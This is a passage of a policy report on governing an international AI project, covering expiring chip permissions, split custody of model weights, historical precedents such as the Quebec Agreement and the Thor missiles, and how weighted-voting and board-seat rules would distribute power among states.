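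Protection against a real seizure would suffer much less. If the United States took over and each of the other eight founders had an even chance of daring to respond, at least one would act 99.6% of the time, and at least two 96.5% of the time. A two-founder switch therefore looks better than a one-founder switch if the founders decide independently. They might not, because all eight would face the same American threats. Getting a second signature also takes time.

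A stop signal also has to reach the machines, and the host government could block it because it controls the site. It would be safer if the machines' permission to run expired unless the founders kept renewing it. An incumbent would then need the others' active help to continue, and they could stop it by refusing to renew. The drawback is that a failed negotiation would stop the project just as a seizure would.

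### Chips that enforce shared rules

Permissions that expire are central to a proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. In the basic design described by Petrie and colleagues, a tamper-proof case would hold each AI chip and a second, smaller processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor could encrypt whatever left the chip and sign statements about what the chip had done, for instance that a training run had stayed below a certain number of FLOP. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could be set to disable the chip permanently.

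Governments could use the device only to check each other's claims, or they could also load it with rules that stop the chip from running forbidden computations. The chip would accept new rules only if enough governments had signed them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider who should sign. If a few major states must all agree, none can change the rules to suit itself, but the rules can be only as strict as the least strict state will accept. If a large majority is enough, it could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or force the leading state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. Smaller states that would otherwise be excluded could sign as a bloc with one shared key.

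Rules would also expire, perhaps every three months, and a chip without newly signed rules would lock. Any signatory could then threaten to shut down the whole system by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules while talks continued. With three signatories, any two could still blackmail the third by refusing the extension. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome this leverage, because weaker signatories could use it to demand a fairer share of the benefits or more caution. A fallback that always allowed small computations would reduce the damage from a deadlock, but they think it would be very hard to build into early versions.

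The same hardware could let a leading state share its model irrevocably with outsiders. The state could place the model on chips in another country, where the local government could use it privately but not copy or alter it. In the example of A and B, this would raise B's outside option for as long as the model stayed useful. An order like the one Washington gave Anthropic in June could not cut B off.

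The signatures would make a sudden exit difficult, because no single state could rewrite the rules on its existing chips. A state with its own chip industry could still leave slowly by making chips without the device, but the others would have some time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments might keep the chip supply chain spread over several states, so that no single state could leave in this way.

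Their most surprising conclusion is that binding rules could be less stable than mutual checking. They model two rivals who each value the agreement at 1, victory in a race at 1.5 and defeat at 0. An unrestrained race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, also worth 0. A state that breaks the agreement first and then wins with probability p can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × p, so it does better by keeping the agreement as long as p is below about 74%. If the rivals only check each other, the victim can respond as soon as it detects the breach, which keeps p close to 50%. If rules lock everyone's chips and one state finds a way around them, its rival's chips stay locked, and p could be much higher. The cheating state might also refuse to agree to any fix to the rules.

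The result depends heavily on what winning is worth. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on p drops to about 56%. Fear of catastrophe raises the limit. If winning is worth 2 but there is a one-in-three chance of disaster, the limit is back at about 75%.

As of April 2025, this was a research programme. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant was feasible, but they expected strong physical protection and good checking methods to take perhaps several years. They thought early versions might have to compromise on security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers options ranging from purpose-built hardware to new firmware or software for existing chips. Chips already in use would remain outside the system until their owners replaced or modified them.

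Rival governments would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make a processor and that the chip would run only when both processors gave the same output. Other countries could trust it as long as the blocs did not collude, so the design would do little to reassure anyone worried about a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

### Britain's consent to the atomic bomb

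The United States once needed another state's permission to use a decisive weapon. The Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in August 1943, merged the British atomic project with the much larger American one. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* gives the clause on use: "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent." A note in the State Department's published records confirms that the clause required British agreement before the United States used the bomb against Japan. Britain agreed in July 1945.

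That proves little about the strength of the check, because Britain did not want to refuse. If it had refused, the Americans could still have used the bomb. They had every bomb and every aircraft prepared to drop one, and the agreement set no penalty for ignoring a refusal.

Britain's bargaining power was shrinking even before it signed the 1943 agreement. In 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, warned Churchill that Britain's early research was losing value and that Britain should use it to bargain while it could. That October, Roosevelt's advisers persuaded him to go ahead without Britain, despite an understanding that the two countries would exchange information freely. The agreement came after the advisers decided that a few British scientists would be useful.

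The partnership also depended on very few people. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration should continue after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Tube Alloys was the British code name for the bomb project. By July 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, was asking the British for a copy of the agreement, and Churchill sent a photograph of it with a note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Congress did not know about the Hyde Park or Quebec agreements when it passed the McMahon Act in 1946, which ended technical cooperation. A congressional committee first heard a summary of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947. In January 1948 a new arrangement replaced it, and Britain gave up its say over the bomb in return for limited technical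 information.

Britain got further by building its own weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States signed a much more generous agreement on nuclear cooperation. Soviet advances also pushed Washington toward the agreement. The British tests drew on what British scientists had learned in the American project, which the United States could not take back.

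### Two keys on one missile

The Thor missile arrangement added a physical lock, which the Quebec Agreement lacked. Between 1958 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated sixty American-made Thor nuclear missiles in eastern England. A British officer held the key needed to launch, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. The two governments had agreed to decide jointly on any launch, and the United States kept ownership of the warheads.

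The arrangement held for as long as the missiles were there. Each government had its own officer at the site, and a missile could not be launched unless both acted. But neither government ever tried to launch against the other's wishes, so nobody knows whether it would have survived a real dispute. Britain's key also covered only the missiles on British soil. The United States could have used its bombers at home, and by 1963 it had intercontinental missiles, so it no longer needed the Thors.

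A founder that could switch off a data centre in Canada or Japan would be in a similar position. It could deny the United States half of the project's computing power, but the other half would be in the United States, along with most of the world's private AI chips.

### The internet's master key

Split custody already protects the internet's address system, which translates names into the numbers that computers use. A master signing key at the top of the system lets computers check that an answer is genuine. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, keeps the key in secure devices at two American sites. Since 2010 it has normally used the key about four times a year, in a public ceremony that it streams online. Seven volunteers from the internet community serve each site, and at least three must take part to activate the key.

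The ceremonies have continued for sixteen years, partly because their rules are flexible. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped travel, several volunteers sent the keys to their safe-deposit boxes to ICANN staff and followed the ceremony remotely. The staff prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. Everyone accepted this as sensible, but for that ceremony the separation of custody depended on trusting the staff.

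Nobody has had much to gain by abusing the system. The US government could seize both sites, and the foreign volunteers could not stop them. But the master key is useful only while network operators around the world choose to rely on it, and they could switch to another if they saw it misused on any scale. Stolen model weights, by contrast, would keep working without anyone else's cooperation, as long as the thief had enough chips.

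## Weighted votes and double majorities

States that share custody of a model must still agree on when to unlock it and on matters that the keys don't control, such as who may join the club. International bodies often make such decisions by weighted voting, in which states hold different numbers of votes, usually based on their financial contributions. The voting rule determines how much power each state has to block or compel a decision.

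In a council with 100 votes where decisions need 51, a group with 51 votes can impose a decision on the other members, and a group with 50 can block one. If the threshold rises to 85, imposing a decision takes 85 votes and blocking one takes only 16. At 100, any member can block any decision. High thresholds therefore favor members who are content with the status quo.

A double majority rule requires a decision to win two separate counts, for instance one weighted by money and one with equal votes for each state. Poor states carry little weight in the first but may be numerous enough to block a decision in the second. They still cannot pass anything without the rich states.

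### A veto at 85%

IMF quotas, and therefore votes, mainly reflect the size of each country's economy. Most decisions, including loans, need only a majority of the votes cast, so no country has a formal veto over lending. Amending the IMF's constitution, changing quotas or enlarging the Executive Board requires 85% of the vote. The United States has about 16.5%, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, so it alone can block any of these changes.

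Mountford (2008) points out in *The Formal Governance Structure of the International Monetary Fund* that the 85% is a share of all the votes in the institution, not only of those cast, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A country that wants to stop an amendment without offending anyone can abstain.

The United States can also use its veto to block changes that would take the veto away. GlobalCapital cites reports that if members applied the 2010 quota formula again, China would gain more than 7 percentage points and the United States would lose about 2.5. That would leave the United States with roughly 14%, less than the 15% it needs to block. But the change would need 85%, so it cannot happen unless the United States agrees.

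Amendments to the IMF's constitution already need a double majority. They take effect once three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, have accepted them, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. Counting members as well as votes helps small countries a great deal. In 2008 the 23 mostly French-speaking African countries that shared one director held 1.41% of the votes but made up 12% of the membership, a share almost nine times as large.

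### Counting states as well as money

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects, mostly in developing countries. It first used the World Bank's voting system, which weights votes by each country's share of the Bank's capital. Developing countries wanted something more democratic, and the members replaced that system in 1994, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025).

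Under the Global Environment Facility's *Rules of Procedure for the GEF Council* (2024), a formal vote passes only if its supporters include at least 60% of participating states and account for at least 60% of all contributions. A decision can therefore be blocked by more than 40% of the states or by donors that have given more than 40% of the money. Each Council member may cast the votes of the countries it represents separately, whereas an IMF director elected by several countries must cast all their votes together, even if the countries disagree.

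The GEF counts contributions cumulatively, from its pilot phase onwards. Suppose one donor gives 10 a year for twenty years and then stops, while a newcomer starts giving 20 a year. The newcomer needs ten years to match the old donor's weight. If an AI club counted money this way, its founders would keep much of their voting power long after others had begun to pay more.

Formal votes at the GEF are slow. If consensus looks out of reach, any Council member can demand a vote, but the Council may hold it only at the meeting after the one that received the written motion. The Council normally meets in June and December, and a special meeting needs four weeks' notice. Under similar rules, a large AI training run could finish before the vote took place.

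The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, which helps developing countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, balances votes between groups of countries instead of weighting them by money. Its Executive Committee has seven developed and seven developing countries, each with one vote. Under the rules published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the committee decides by consensus if possible. Otherwise, a decision needs two-thirds of the countries present and voting, including a majority of each group. This is meant to keep donors and recipients from dominating each other, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*.

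When all fourteen countries vote, two-thirds means ten votes, so any five opponents can block a decision. The requirement for a majority in each group changes the outcome only when all seven countries of one group and three of the other vote in favour. The decision then has ten votes but fails because the other group voted 4–3 against it. Four opponents can therefore block a decision if they all belong to the same group. The committee counts only the countries that vote, so an abstention doesn't have the effect of a vote against, whereas under the IMF's 85% rule it does.

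### Chambers of interest at the seabed authority

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Its 36-member Council votes under a 1994 agreement that revised the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Three groups of four states form separate chambers: large consumers or importers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters that mine the same metals on land. The Council's developing states outside these groups form a fourth chamber. If consensus fails, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority of any chamber can block it. Three investor states can therefore stop a measure that the other 33 members support.

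The same agreement reverses the default for mining plans. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the plan counts as approved unless the Council votes to reject it, normally within 60 days. Rejection requires two-thirds of those voting and a majority in every chamber. If 34 members vote to reject a plan and two investor states vote to keep it, the investors' chamber splits 2–2, short of a majority, and the plan goes ahead.

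Two states can thus impose a mining plan on 34 others by blocking the vote that would have stopped it.

### Why formal votes are rare

| Body | What a formal vote needs | Smallest group sure to block |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, major decisions | 85% of all votes | The United States alone |
| Global Environment Facility | 60% of states and 60% of contributions | Donors of over 40% of the money, or over 40% of states |
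| Montreal Protocol fund | Two-thirds, with a majority of each group | Four countries in one group |
| Seabed authority, ordinary matters of substance | Two-thirds, with no chamber opposed | Three of the four states in a small chamber |

All four bodies prefer consensus. Any IMF director can call for a formal vote, but Mountford writes that this rarely happens, and *Formal governance matters* (Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis, 2025) still describes votes as rare. The IMF's governors, usually finance ministers or central bank heads, vote more often because they can do it by mail. They elect directors and set directors' pay that way, and the IMF's *Official Business of the Fund* (2021) reports the result of one such ballot.

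The Montreal Protocol fund seems never to have needed its voting rule. An undated slide presentation, *The Multilateral Fund Governance, Business Model, Access*, says the fund's committee has always decided by consensus. The GEF also works by consensus, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Comparative Advantage, Adequacy of Funding / Financing, Health of the Expanded GEF Partnership* (2017). The seabed authority's Council has mostly decided matters of substance the same way. It is harder to establish exactly how many formal votes the GEF and the Council have held.

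A voting rule can matter even if nobody calls a vote, because every member can work out who would win. At the IMF, the chairman announces the "sense of the meeting", which the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* defines as a position whose supporters have enough votes to win if the board voted. The Secretary keeps an informal count. What the IMF calls consensus is therefore close to a weighted vote without a formal ballot. The Bretton Woods Project complained in *Double majority decision making at the IMF* (2007) that the chairman's reading was subjective and that developing countries felt increasingly alienated as discussions became shorter.

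All four bodies show that strong states will sign rules under which others can block them. But the bodies have held few formal votes, so they are weak evidence of what such a state does after openly losing a vote on something it regards as vital, which is the hardest case for AI.

### Measuring power by counting swings

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. A state with 51 of 100 votes, for example, has all the power under simple majority. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures power by listing every possible combination of supporters. A state has a "swing" in a winning combination if the motion would fail without its votes. Its index is its share of all swings.

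Forethought's plan makes a convenient small case, with 52% of the votes for the United States, 15% for the other eight founders together, 10% for states in good standing and 23% for buyers. Suppose for now that countries buy the whole 23% and that each of these groups votes as one. If a motion needs two-thirds, six combinations can pass it:

- the United States and the founders (67)
- the United States and the buyers (75)
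- the United States, the founders and the states in good standing (77)
- the United States, the buyers and the states in good standing (85)
- the United States, the founders and the buyers (90)
- all four (100)

The United States has a swing in all six winning combinations. The founders have a swing in the two that leave out the buyers, and the buyers have one in the two that leave out the founders. The states in good standing never have a swing, because every combination that includes them would win without them. The United States therefore has six of the ten swings, or 60%.

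| Rule | United States | Other founders | Buyers | States in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 85%, as at the IMF | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Two-thirds, plus six of the nine founders | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The states in good standing would own 10% of the project but, voting as a group, would have no influence on decisions that needed two-thirds of the vote. The buyers would own 50% more than the eight founders combined but have the same power over those decisions.

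The American index falls as the threshold rises, although the United States can veto a motion under every rule in the table. At 85% only three combinations can pass a motion, and all three include both the buyers and the United States. The pattern is the same at the IMF. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports the economist Dennis Leech's findings that American power there is much greater than the American share of the votes, that it falls steeply as the required majority rises, and that the 85% rule severely limits the IMF's ability to act.

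The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but allies vote together more often than rivals do. It also gives equal weight to the power to block a decision and the power to compel one. A state that wants only to protect its lead might accept a lower index in exchange for a secure veto.

### What one missing clause does to Forethought's plan

The 52% share was a political choice. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, assumes that no such project can succeed without the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. That share gives the United States a veto, but it is harder to say what the other members could block.

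The nine founders together hold 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point above two-thirds. If one of the eight allies refused, the remaining founders would have about 65%. The United States would then need roughly 1.5 points from the buyers or the states in good standing to reach two-thirds.

The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. Under this double majority, any four allies, together holding about 7.5% of the equity, could block a release of the model's weights. The draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Under that text, opponents of the United States would need more than a third of all votes to block a decision, or about 69% of the votes the United States doesn't hold. Even if all eight allies voted against a decision, it would pass if the United States won 15 of the 33 percentage points held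 by everyone else.

The allies would lose most if the founders' condition were omitted. Their index would fall from 50% to 20%, as the last row of the table shows. The states in good standing have an index of zero either way, so the condition protects America's allies but does little for the rest of the world.

The omission becomes more serious once companies buy in, because companies get equity but no votes. The draft doesn't say whether "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all equity or only of the equity that carries votes. If it means only voting equity, and companies buy 22 of the 23 points for sale, the American 52 points would be exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78, and the United States could make every major decision alone.

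The United States might not need the companies to reach two-thirds. Members would sell the 23 points in stages. If unsold equity has no votes, the voting total on the opening day would be 77 and the American share would be 67.5%. The states in good standing may not have votes either, since the draft lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership. In that case, companies would need to own only 12 points for the United States to reach two-thirds.

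The major decisions include amending the treaty, enforcing it and judging whether a country is in good standing. A government with two-thirds of the votes could rewrite the rules and cut off a country's trade in AI without persuading anyone else.

Nobody could stop the United States unless the treaty set the threshold as a share of all equity, as the IMF does with votes. If companies owned all 23 points, only 77 would carry votes, and a major decision would still need 66.7 of them. Opponents with 10.4 points could block it, so six of the eight allies could stop the United States even without the founders' condition.

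The list of major decisions does not include training. Adopting the project's scaling policy, a set of safety rules for building more capable models, would take a two-thirds vote. But once that policy was in place, starting or continuing a particular training run would apparently be a routine matter, so the United States could use its 52% of the vote to approve a run or defeat any motion to pause one.

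### A double majority for two incumbents

Forethought's plan gives one country most of the votes. A club that included both the United States and China would need a different rule, because neither would let the other outvote it. Weighting votes by computing power would not solve this. If votes matched estimated shares of supercomputing power, the United States would have 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%. China would then have a veto only if the threshold were above 85%, because the United States and the others could reach 85% without it.

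*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, suggests another weighting for a forum on AI risk that would agree on non-binding standards. Member states together have twice as many votes as member companies, and each state's votes depend on how many qualifying AI companies it hosts, with a minimum of one. SCSP calls this "double-weighted", but all the votes go into a single count. The weighting would suit a club badly because the treaty would forbid excluded states to host the companies that bring extra votes, leaving those states with one vote each for as long as the treaty lasted.

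Counting the two groups separately is simpler. Suppose a decision needs the consent of both incumbents and 60 of the 100 excluded states. Either incumbent can block it, and so can any 41 excluded states.

| Motion | If it fails | What the excluded states can do |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model's weights | The weights stay locked | 41 can stop it |
| Admit a new incumbent | The club stays at two | 41 can stop it, but no number can force it |
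| Raise the ceiling on capability | The ceiling stays where it is | 41 can stop it |
| Pause a training run | The run continues | Nothing, if the incumbent votes no |
| Share a medical model | The incumbent keeps it to itself | Nothing, if the incumbent votes no |

This rule would guard against a bargain between Washington and Beijing to raise the ceiling for both or to let in a favoured ally. But a vote can stop a release only if the weights are in shared custody, and the incumbents could buy support. If 35 excluded states already sided with them, they would need 25 more to reach 60, and many small states might settle for modest aid. Requiring the 60 states to also represent most of the excluded population would make buying support more expensive.

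Designers also have to decide how to count abstentions. If a motion needs the votes of 60 of all 100 states, a state that fears retaliation can help to block it by staying away. But if 30 states never take part, a motion needs 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%, and the council may be unable to approve even measures that nearly everyone wants.

Pausing a training run is the hard case because the state doing the training could veto the pause even if all 100 excluded states and the rival incumbent voted for it. Barring that state from voting on its own case would let the motion pass, but someone would still have to enforce the pause.

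The alternative is a temporary permit, enforced by expiring chip permissions of the kind Aarne and Petrie describe. If a run lasts 120 days and each permit covers 30, the incumbent has to win a double majority four times, and 41 excluded states can halt the run by refusing a renewal.

Incumbents would object that any 41 states could block an expensive run to force an unrelated concession, such as debt relief. One compromise is to require the full double majority for the first permit and renew it automatically unless 60 excluded states and one incumbent vote to stop. Excluded states could then pause a run with the rival incumbent's support, but they would lose the ability to stop a run that both incumbents wanted.

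None of these rules constrains decisions that the incumbents make before the council first meets. If the treaty sets the first ceiling well above what either incumbent can yet build, 41 excluded states can block an increase, but both incumbents could keep training for years before they needed one.

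## Seats for excluded states on governing boards

A voting rule helps only the states that take part in the vote. Organisations with a hundred or more members usually let a board of a few dozen make decisions between annual meetings, so most excluded states would depend on whoever represented them on the board.

A board member can propose agenda items, vote, make an incumbent answer an objection on the record, and receive reports that other governments may never see. The information may be worth more than the vote. In the earlier example, A gains 30 by breaking its promise. Suppose the excluded states can impose sanctions that lower A's payoff by 100, but only if they find out about the breach. If they have a 20% chance of finding out, the expected penalty is 20 and A cheats. If their board member sees the records of training runs and the chance rises to 60%, the expected penalty is 60 and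 A complies. But if secrecy rules forbid that member to tell the governments it represents, the chance falls back to 20%.

### Designated and elected members at the atomic agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Its 35-member Board of Governors decides most questions by simple majority, with one vote per member. The IAEA statute gives ten seats to the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has no state among those ten, that region's most advanced member also gets a seat. In practice, the outgoing Board designates 13 members each year under these rules. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms, and they cannot run again immediately.

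The designated states therefore help to choose themselves. According to Mayhew's history of the Board's composition, *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". In 1956 Egypt argued that countries claiming a seat for their technical superiority should have to prove it. An expert group in the 1990s largely agreed on the criteria but not on how to weight them. Negotiators would have the same trouble ranking states by AI capability, since one government may have more chips and another better models.

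In practice the regional groups decide whose turn it is for an elected seat. No group has to admit a state, even a neighbour, and a state without a group cannot stand for election. Twelve members still have no group. Kazakhstan spent about thirty years trying to join one. In 2025 it announced that it would run for a Far East seat that the Philippines expected to fill, and the Far East group admitted it after hurried negotiations.

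Members of a group also wait a long time for a seat. The agency has about 180 members, so roughly 167 states share the 22 elected seats. If they took equal turns, each would serve two years in every fifteen, and many generations of AI models would come out between a country's terms.

Each governor answers to the government that sent them, and the other states in the region can only lobby. Those states could threaten to deny a disappointing member its next turn on the board, but that turn may be more than a decade away.

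An early promise of seats was not kept. The states that drafted the statute had informally agreed that Africa and the Middle East would get two elected seats, but at the first election in 1957 the Conference chose Egypt and rejected Morocco, the group's second candidate. In 1961 the Conference tried to fix this by approving an amendment that added two elected seats and took effect in 1963. But it elected no African candidate at the 1961 session. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, an offer that some members called "second-class membership".

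### An enlargement that never took effect

In 1999 the IAEA General Conference voted to enlarge the agency's Board of Governors from 35 to 43 members, with 18 designated and 25 elected. The change takes effect only once two-thirds of all member states accept it. By 2025, 68 had accepted it and 120 were needed. Acceptances rose by an average of one a year from 2017 to 2025, while the number needed rose by about four every three years from 2007 to 2025 because new states kept joining the agency. At those rates the amendment gets further from taking effect each year.

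It also needs a list that assigns every member state to a region, which the Conference must confirm by 90% of those voting. If 150 states vote, 16 can block the list. The main obstacle has been Arab governments' refusal to accept Israel in the Middle East group before a peace settlement. Some diplomats told Mayhew that several draft lists existed, while others said that admitting to even one would be too sensitive.

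An amendment to make room for China among the designated members passed much more easily, because the existing members could hardly ignore China but could ignore the states that would fill other new seats. The Conference adopted it in 1984 and it took effect in 1990.

Opponents of a larger board have arguments beyond self-interest. In the 1980s the United States argued that a 44-member Board would find it harder to reach consensus and would rely more on deals between political blocs. Italy and four other European states replied that more members would make the Board more transparent and give developing regions a greater sense of responsibility. A working group in 1988 tested six formulas for sharing out the seats, including population and financial contributions, and concluded that none was adequate on its own. The only concrete result was that two committees were opened to states outside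 the Board, a change the Board could make without amending the statute. States excluded from an AI club might likewise find it easier to gain access to documents than to gain a vote.

### Boards split down the middle

The Global Fund pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its board has 20 voting members, split equally between donors and implementers. The donor group has eight seats for governments, one for private companies and one for private foundations. The implementer group, which represents those who receive and use the money, has seven seats for developing-country governments, chosen by region, and three for civil society: one for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) from developing countries, one for NGOs from developed countries and one for communities living with the diseases. If consensus fails, a motion needs the support of two-thirds of each group, so four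 implementers can block it.

Each constituency selects its own representative, who answers to it. A health minister might avoid criticising a donor that also sells the country weapons, but a patients' representative has less reason to stay quiet. These representatives are only partly independent, because many NGOs depend on grants from the same rich countries. An AI club could similarly reserve seats for scientists or consumer groups from excluded states, provided that neither an incumbent nor a government friendly to one chose them.

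The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, has 12 board members from developed countries and 12 from developing ones. Of the developing countries' seats, Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have three each. The least developed countries and the small island states have one each, and the last is for developing countries outside those groups. The regional groups and constituencies choose their members, who serve three-year terms. Two co-chairs, one from each half, run the meetings. Observers from civil society and business can speak but not vote.

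Splitting seats equally between developed and developing countries can deadlock a board. In July 2018 the Green Climate Fund's board members spent much of a meeting arguing about the agenda and approved no new projects, and the executive director resigned. A year later the board adopted a voting procedure for cases where consensus failed. The equal split also didn't keep the United States, the largest economy, on the board. It gave up its seat in January 2026.

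Rich states risk little by accepting equal representation on these boards, because the boards mainly decide how to spend money donors have already chosen to give. An AI board, by contrast, would vote on the incumbents' own laboratories. The IAEA offers no precedent for that either. A governor from Ghana can learn about Japan's plutonium but not about American warheads, because the agency's inspections are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons.

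### Sharing a seat at the IMF

The IMF has 191 members and 25 executive directors. The largest members have a director each, and the rest form constituencies that each share one. Some constituencies combine creditors with borrowers. Canada shares a director with Ireland and ten Caribbean countries. Switzerland and Poland share one with Kazakhstan and several of its neighbours.

Canada has about two-thirds of its constituency's votes, so it can choose the director alone, and it has chosen a Canadian. A director must cast the group's votes as a block, so the Caribbean members' votes would count in favour of a decision that Canada supported even if they all opposed it. Their objection would reach the board only if the director or a colleague raised it. Elections take place every two years, and members cannot remove a director between them.

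Shared seats have advantages. A small borrower gets regular access to an office whose staff follow every loan, and its director may have influence with other creditors. Members can also leave a constituency at election time, so a leader that needs its partners' votes has a reason to consult them, though Canada needs those votes less than most leaders do. A member can also send its own representative to speak when the board discusses a matter that particularly affects it.

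In an AI club, shared seats could undo much of the protection that voting rules provide. Suppose 100 excluded states form ten groups of ten, each with one board member. If each board member follows the majority in its group, a motion can pass with six supporters in each of six groups, or 36 of the 100 states. If the leading state in each group decides alone, an incumbent needs to win over only six governments. Letting each board member split the group's votes, as the Global Environment Facility does, would let the count reflect each state's position. The smaller states would still need a way to find out what their representative said in closed meetings.

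### The walk-out of 1982

Excluded states that win seats and a majority still have to consider how an incumbent will react when it loses a vote. One example comes from the IAEA's General Conference on 24 September 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

That morning the IAEA Conference rejected a resolution to suspend Israel. Suspension needed a two-thirds majority and, as opponents pointed out, a recommendation from the Board, which had made none. In the afternoon Iraq proposed rejecting the credentials of Israel's delegates, the documents that entitled them to take part. Rejecting credentials needed only a simple majority. The American delegate warned that his country would leave the session and reconsider its role in the agency if the proposal passed.

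Iraq's proposal initially failed on a 40–40 tie. Madagascar's delegate then said he had been present and wanted to vote in favour. The president had already announced the result but, on the advice of the agency's legal director, agreed to count his vote. The United States appealed the ruling and lost by 40 votes to 37. The proposal passed by 41 to 40, and the American, British and Italian delegations left, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983).

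The majority gained almost nothing, because the session had only about an hour left and Israel kept its membership (The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency*). But the United States stopped all its payments to the agency, and Congress then made $10 million conditional on the Board certifying that Israel could participate fully. President Ronald Reagan lifted the boycott in February 1983 (The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)*, 1983). In 1985 Washington threatened to suspend its activities again if the Conference barred Israel (Los Angeles Times' *The World*, 1985).

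The walk-out also hurt the United States. Its State Department concluded that the agency was valuable and the country should return. Critics complained that the boycott had weakened the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The American objection had some merit. France agreed that counting a vote after the announcement was unprecedented, and Denmark argued that the Conference had in effect suspended a member by a simple majority.

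An incumbent could do more damage by walking out of an AI club than the United States did by walking out of the IAEA in 1982. The IAEA lost money and American technical help for a few months, but it could still inspect other countries. A club's board would lose access to the laboratories it was created to oversee. Incumbents could also cite the 1982 dispute as proof that a majority will use a technical body to pursue unrelated quarrels. The treaty could address this fear by limiting the board to AI matters and requiring the same large majority for every method of barring a member. The excluded states would give up some leverage, but incumbents would lose a respectable excuse to leave.

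### What a board member would need to see

A Kenyan board member voting on a permit for an American company's next training run would need to know how much compute the run would use, how the company's previous model had performed in safety tests, and whether that model had been involved in serious incidents. She would also want to know how the US government was using that model, since an attack on another country's networks might not show up in the company's records.

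Incumbents could offer a governor from an excluded state a one-page summary saying that the risks were acceptable. They would have some good reasons to withhold the details, because a full report on how a model helped testers design a pathogen could be dangerous. The IAEA faces a milder version of this problem. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, and its standard inspection agreement lets them give the Board specific information about a country only as far as the agency's work requires. Governors therefore depend heavily on the staff's conclusions.

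That arrangement requires staff whom both sides trust. Under the IAEA statute, officials may not take instructions from governments, and the agency must hire for competence first and then consider geographical spread. An AI body that followed the same rule would probably recruit many people from American and Chinese companies, where most of the experience is. Even honest recruits could share their former employers' view of which risks are normal.

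A better arrangement would let excluded states choose a few technical advisers, who would read the full test results at a secure site. The advisers could tell board members whether the results supported the summary, without passing on dangerous details. Small states would need the club to pay for this. The Global Fund already helps its implementer constituencies with the cost of preparing for meetings.

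The incumbent would probably insist on security clearance for the advisers. If it could refuse clearance indefinitely, it could keep the posts empty, as the United States did with the WTO's appeal judges. The treaty could instead let an adviser start work after 30 days unless an independent panel upheld the refusal.

A treaty could not stop Washington and Beijing from settling a question privately before the board met, but a rule could at least require them to circulate proposals three weeks in advance and let any three members postpone a vote on a late one. Postponement would help only if the training run at issue had to wait for the vote.

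### An AI organisation with no published seating plan

At the launch of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The organisation is outside the UN system, and its founders include Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to Caixin Global (2026). China's legislature has since ratified the founding agreement, and the Foreign Ministry now counts 38 founding members, according to the blogger Mchunu's report from a ministry briefing (*China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

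The official announcements don't describe a governing board, a voting rule or a procedure for choosing the head. China usually publishes treaties that its legislature has ratified, so the agreement's text may fill some of these gaps. For a member such as Ethiopia, the most revealing provision would be a right to information about Chinese AI developers, which none of the announcements mentions.

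## Whether more voice for weaker states has changed outcomes

A country can use a seat on a governing board to get something for itself, such as a larger loan, or to make a stronger state change its plans. Only the second use would constrain an incumbent in an AI club. Researchers have measured the gains to seat-holders far more often, because aid and loans are recorded, while governments rarely explain why they drop a plan.

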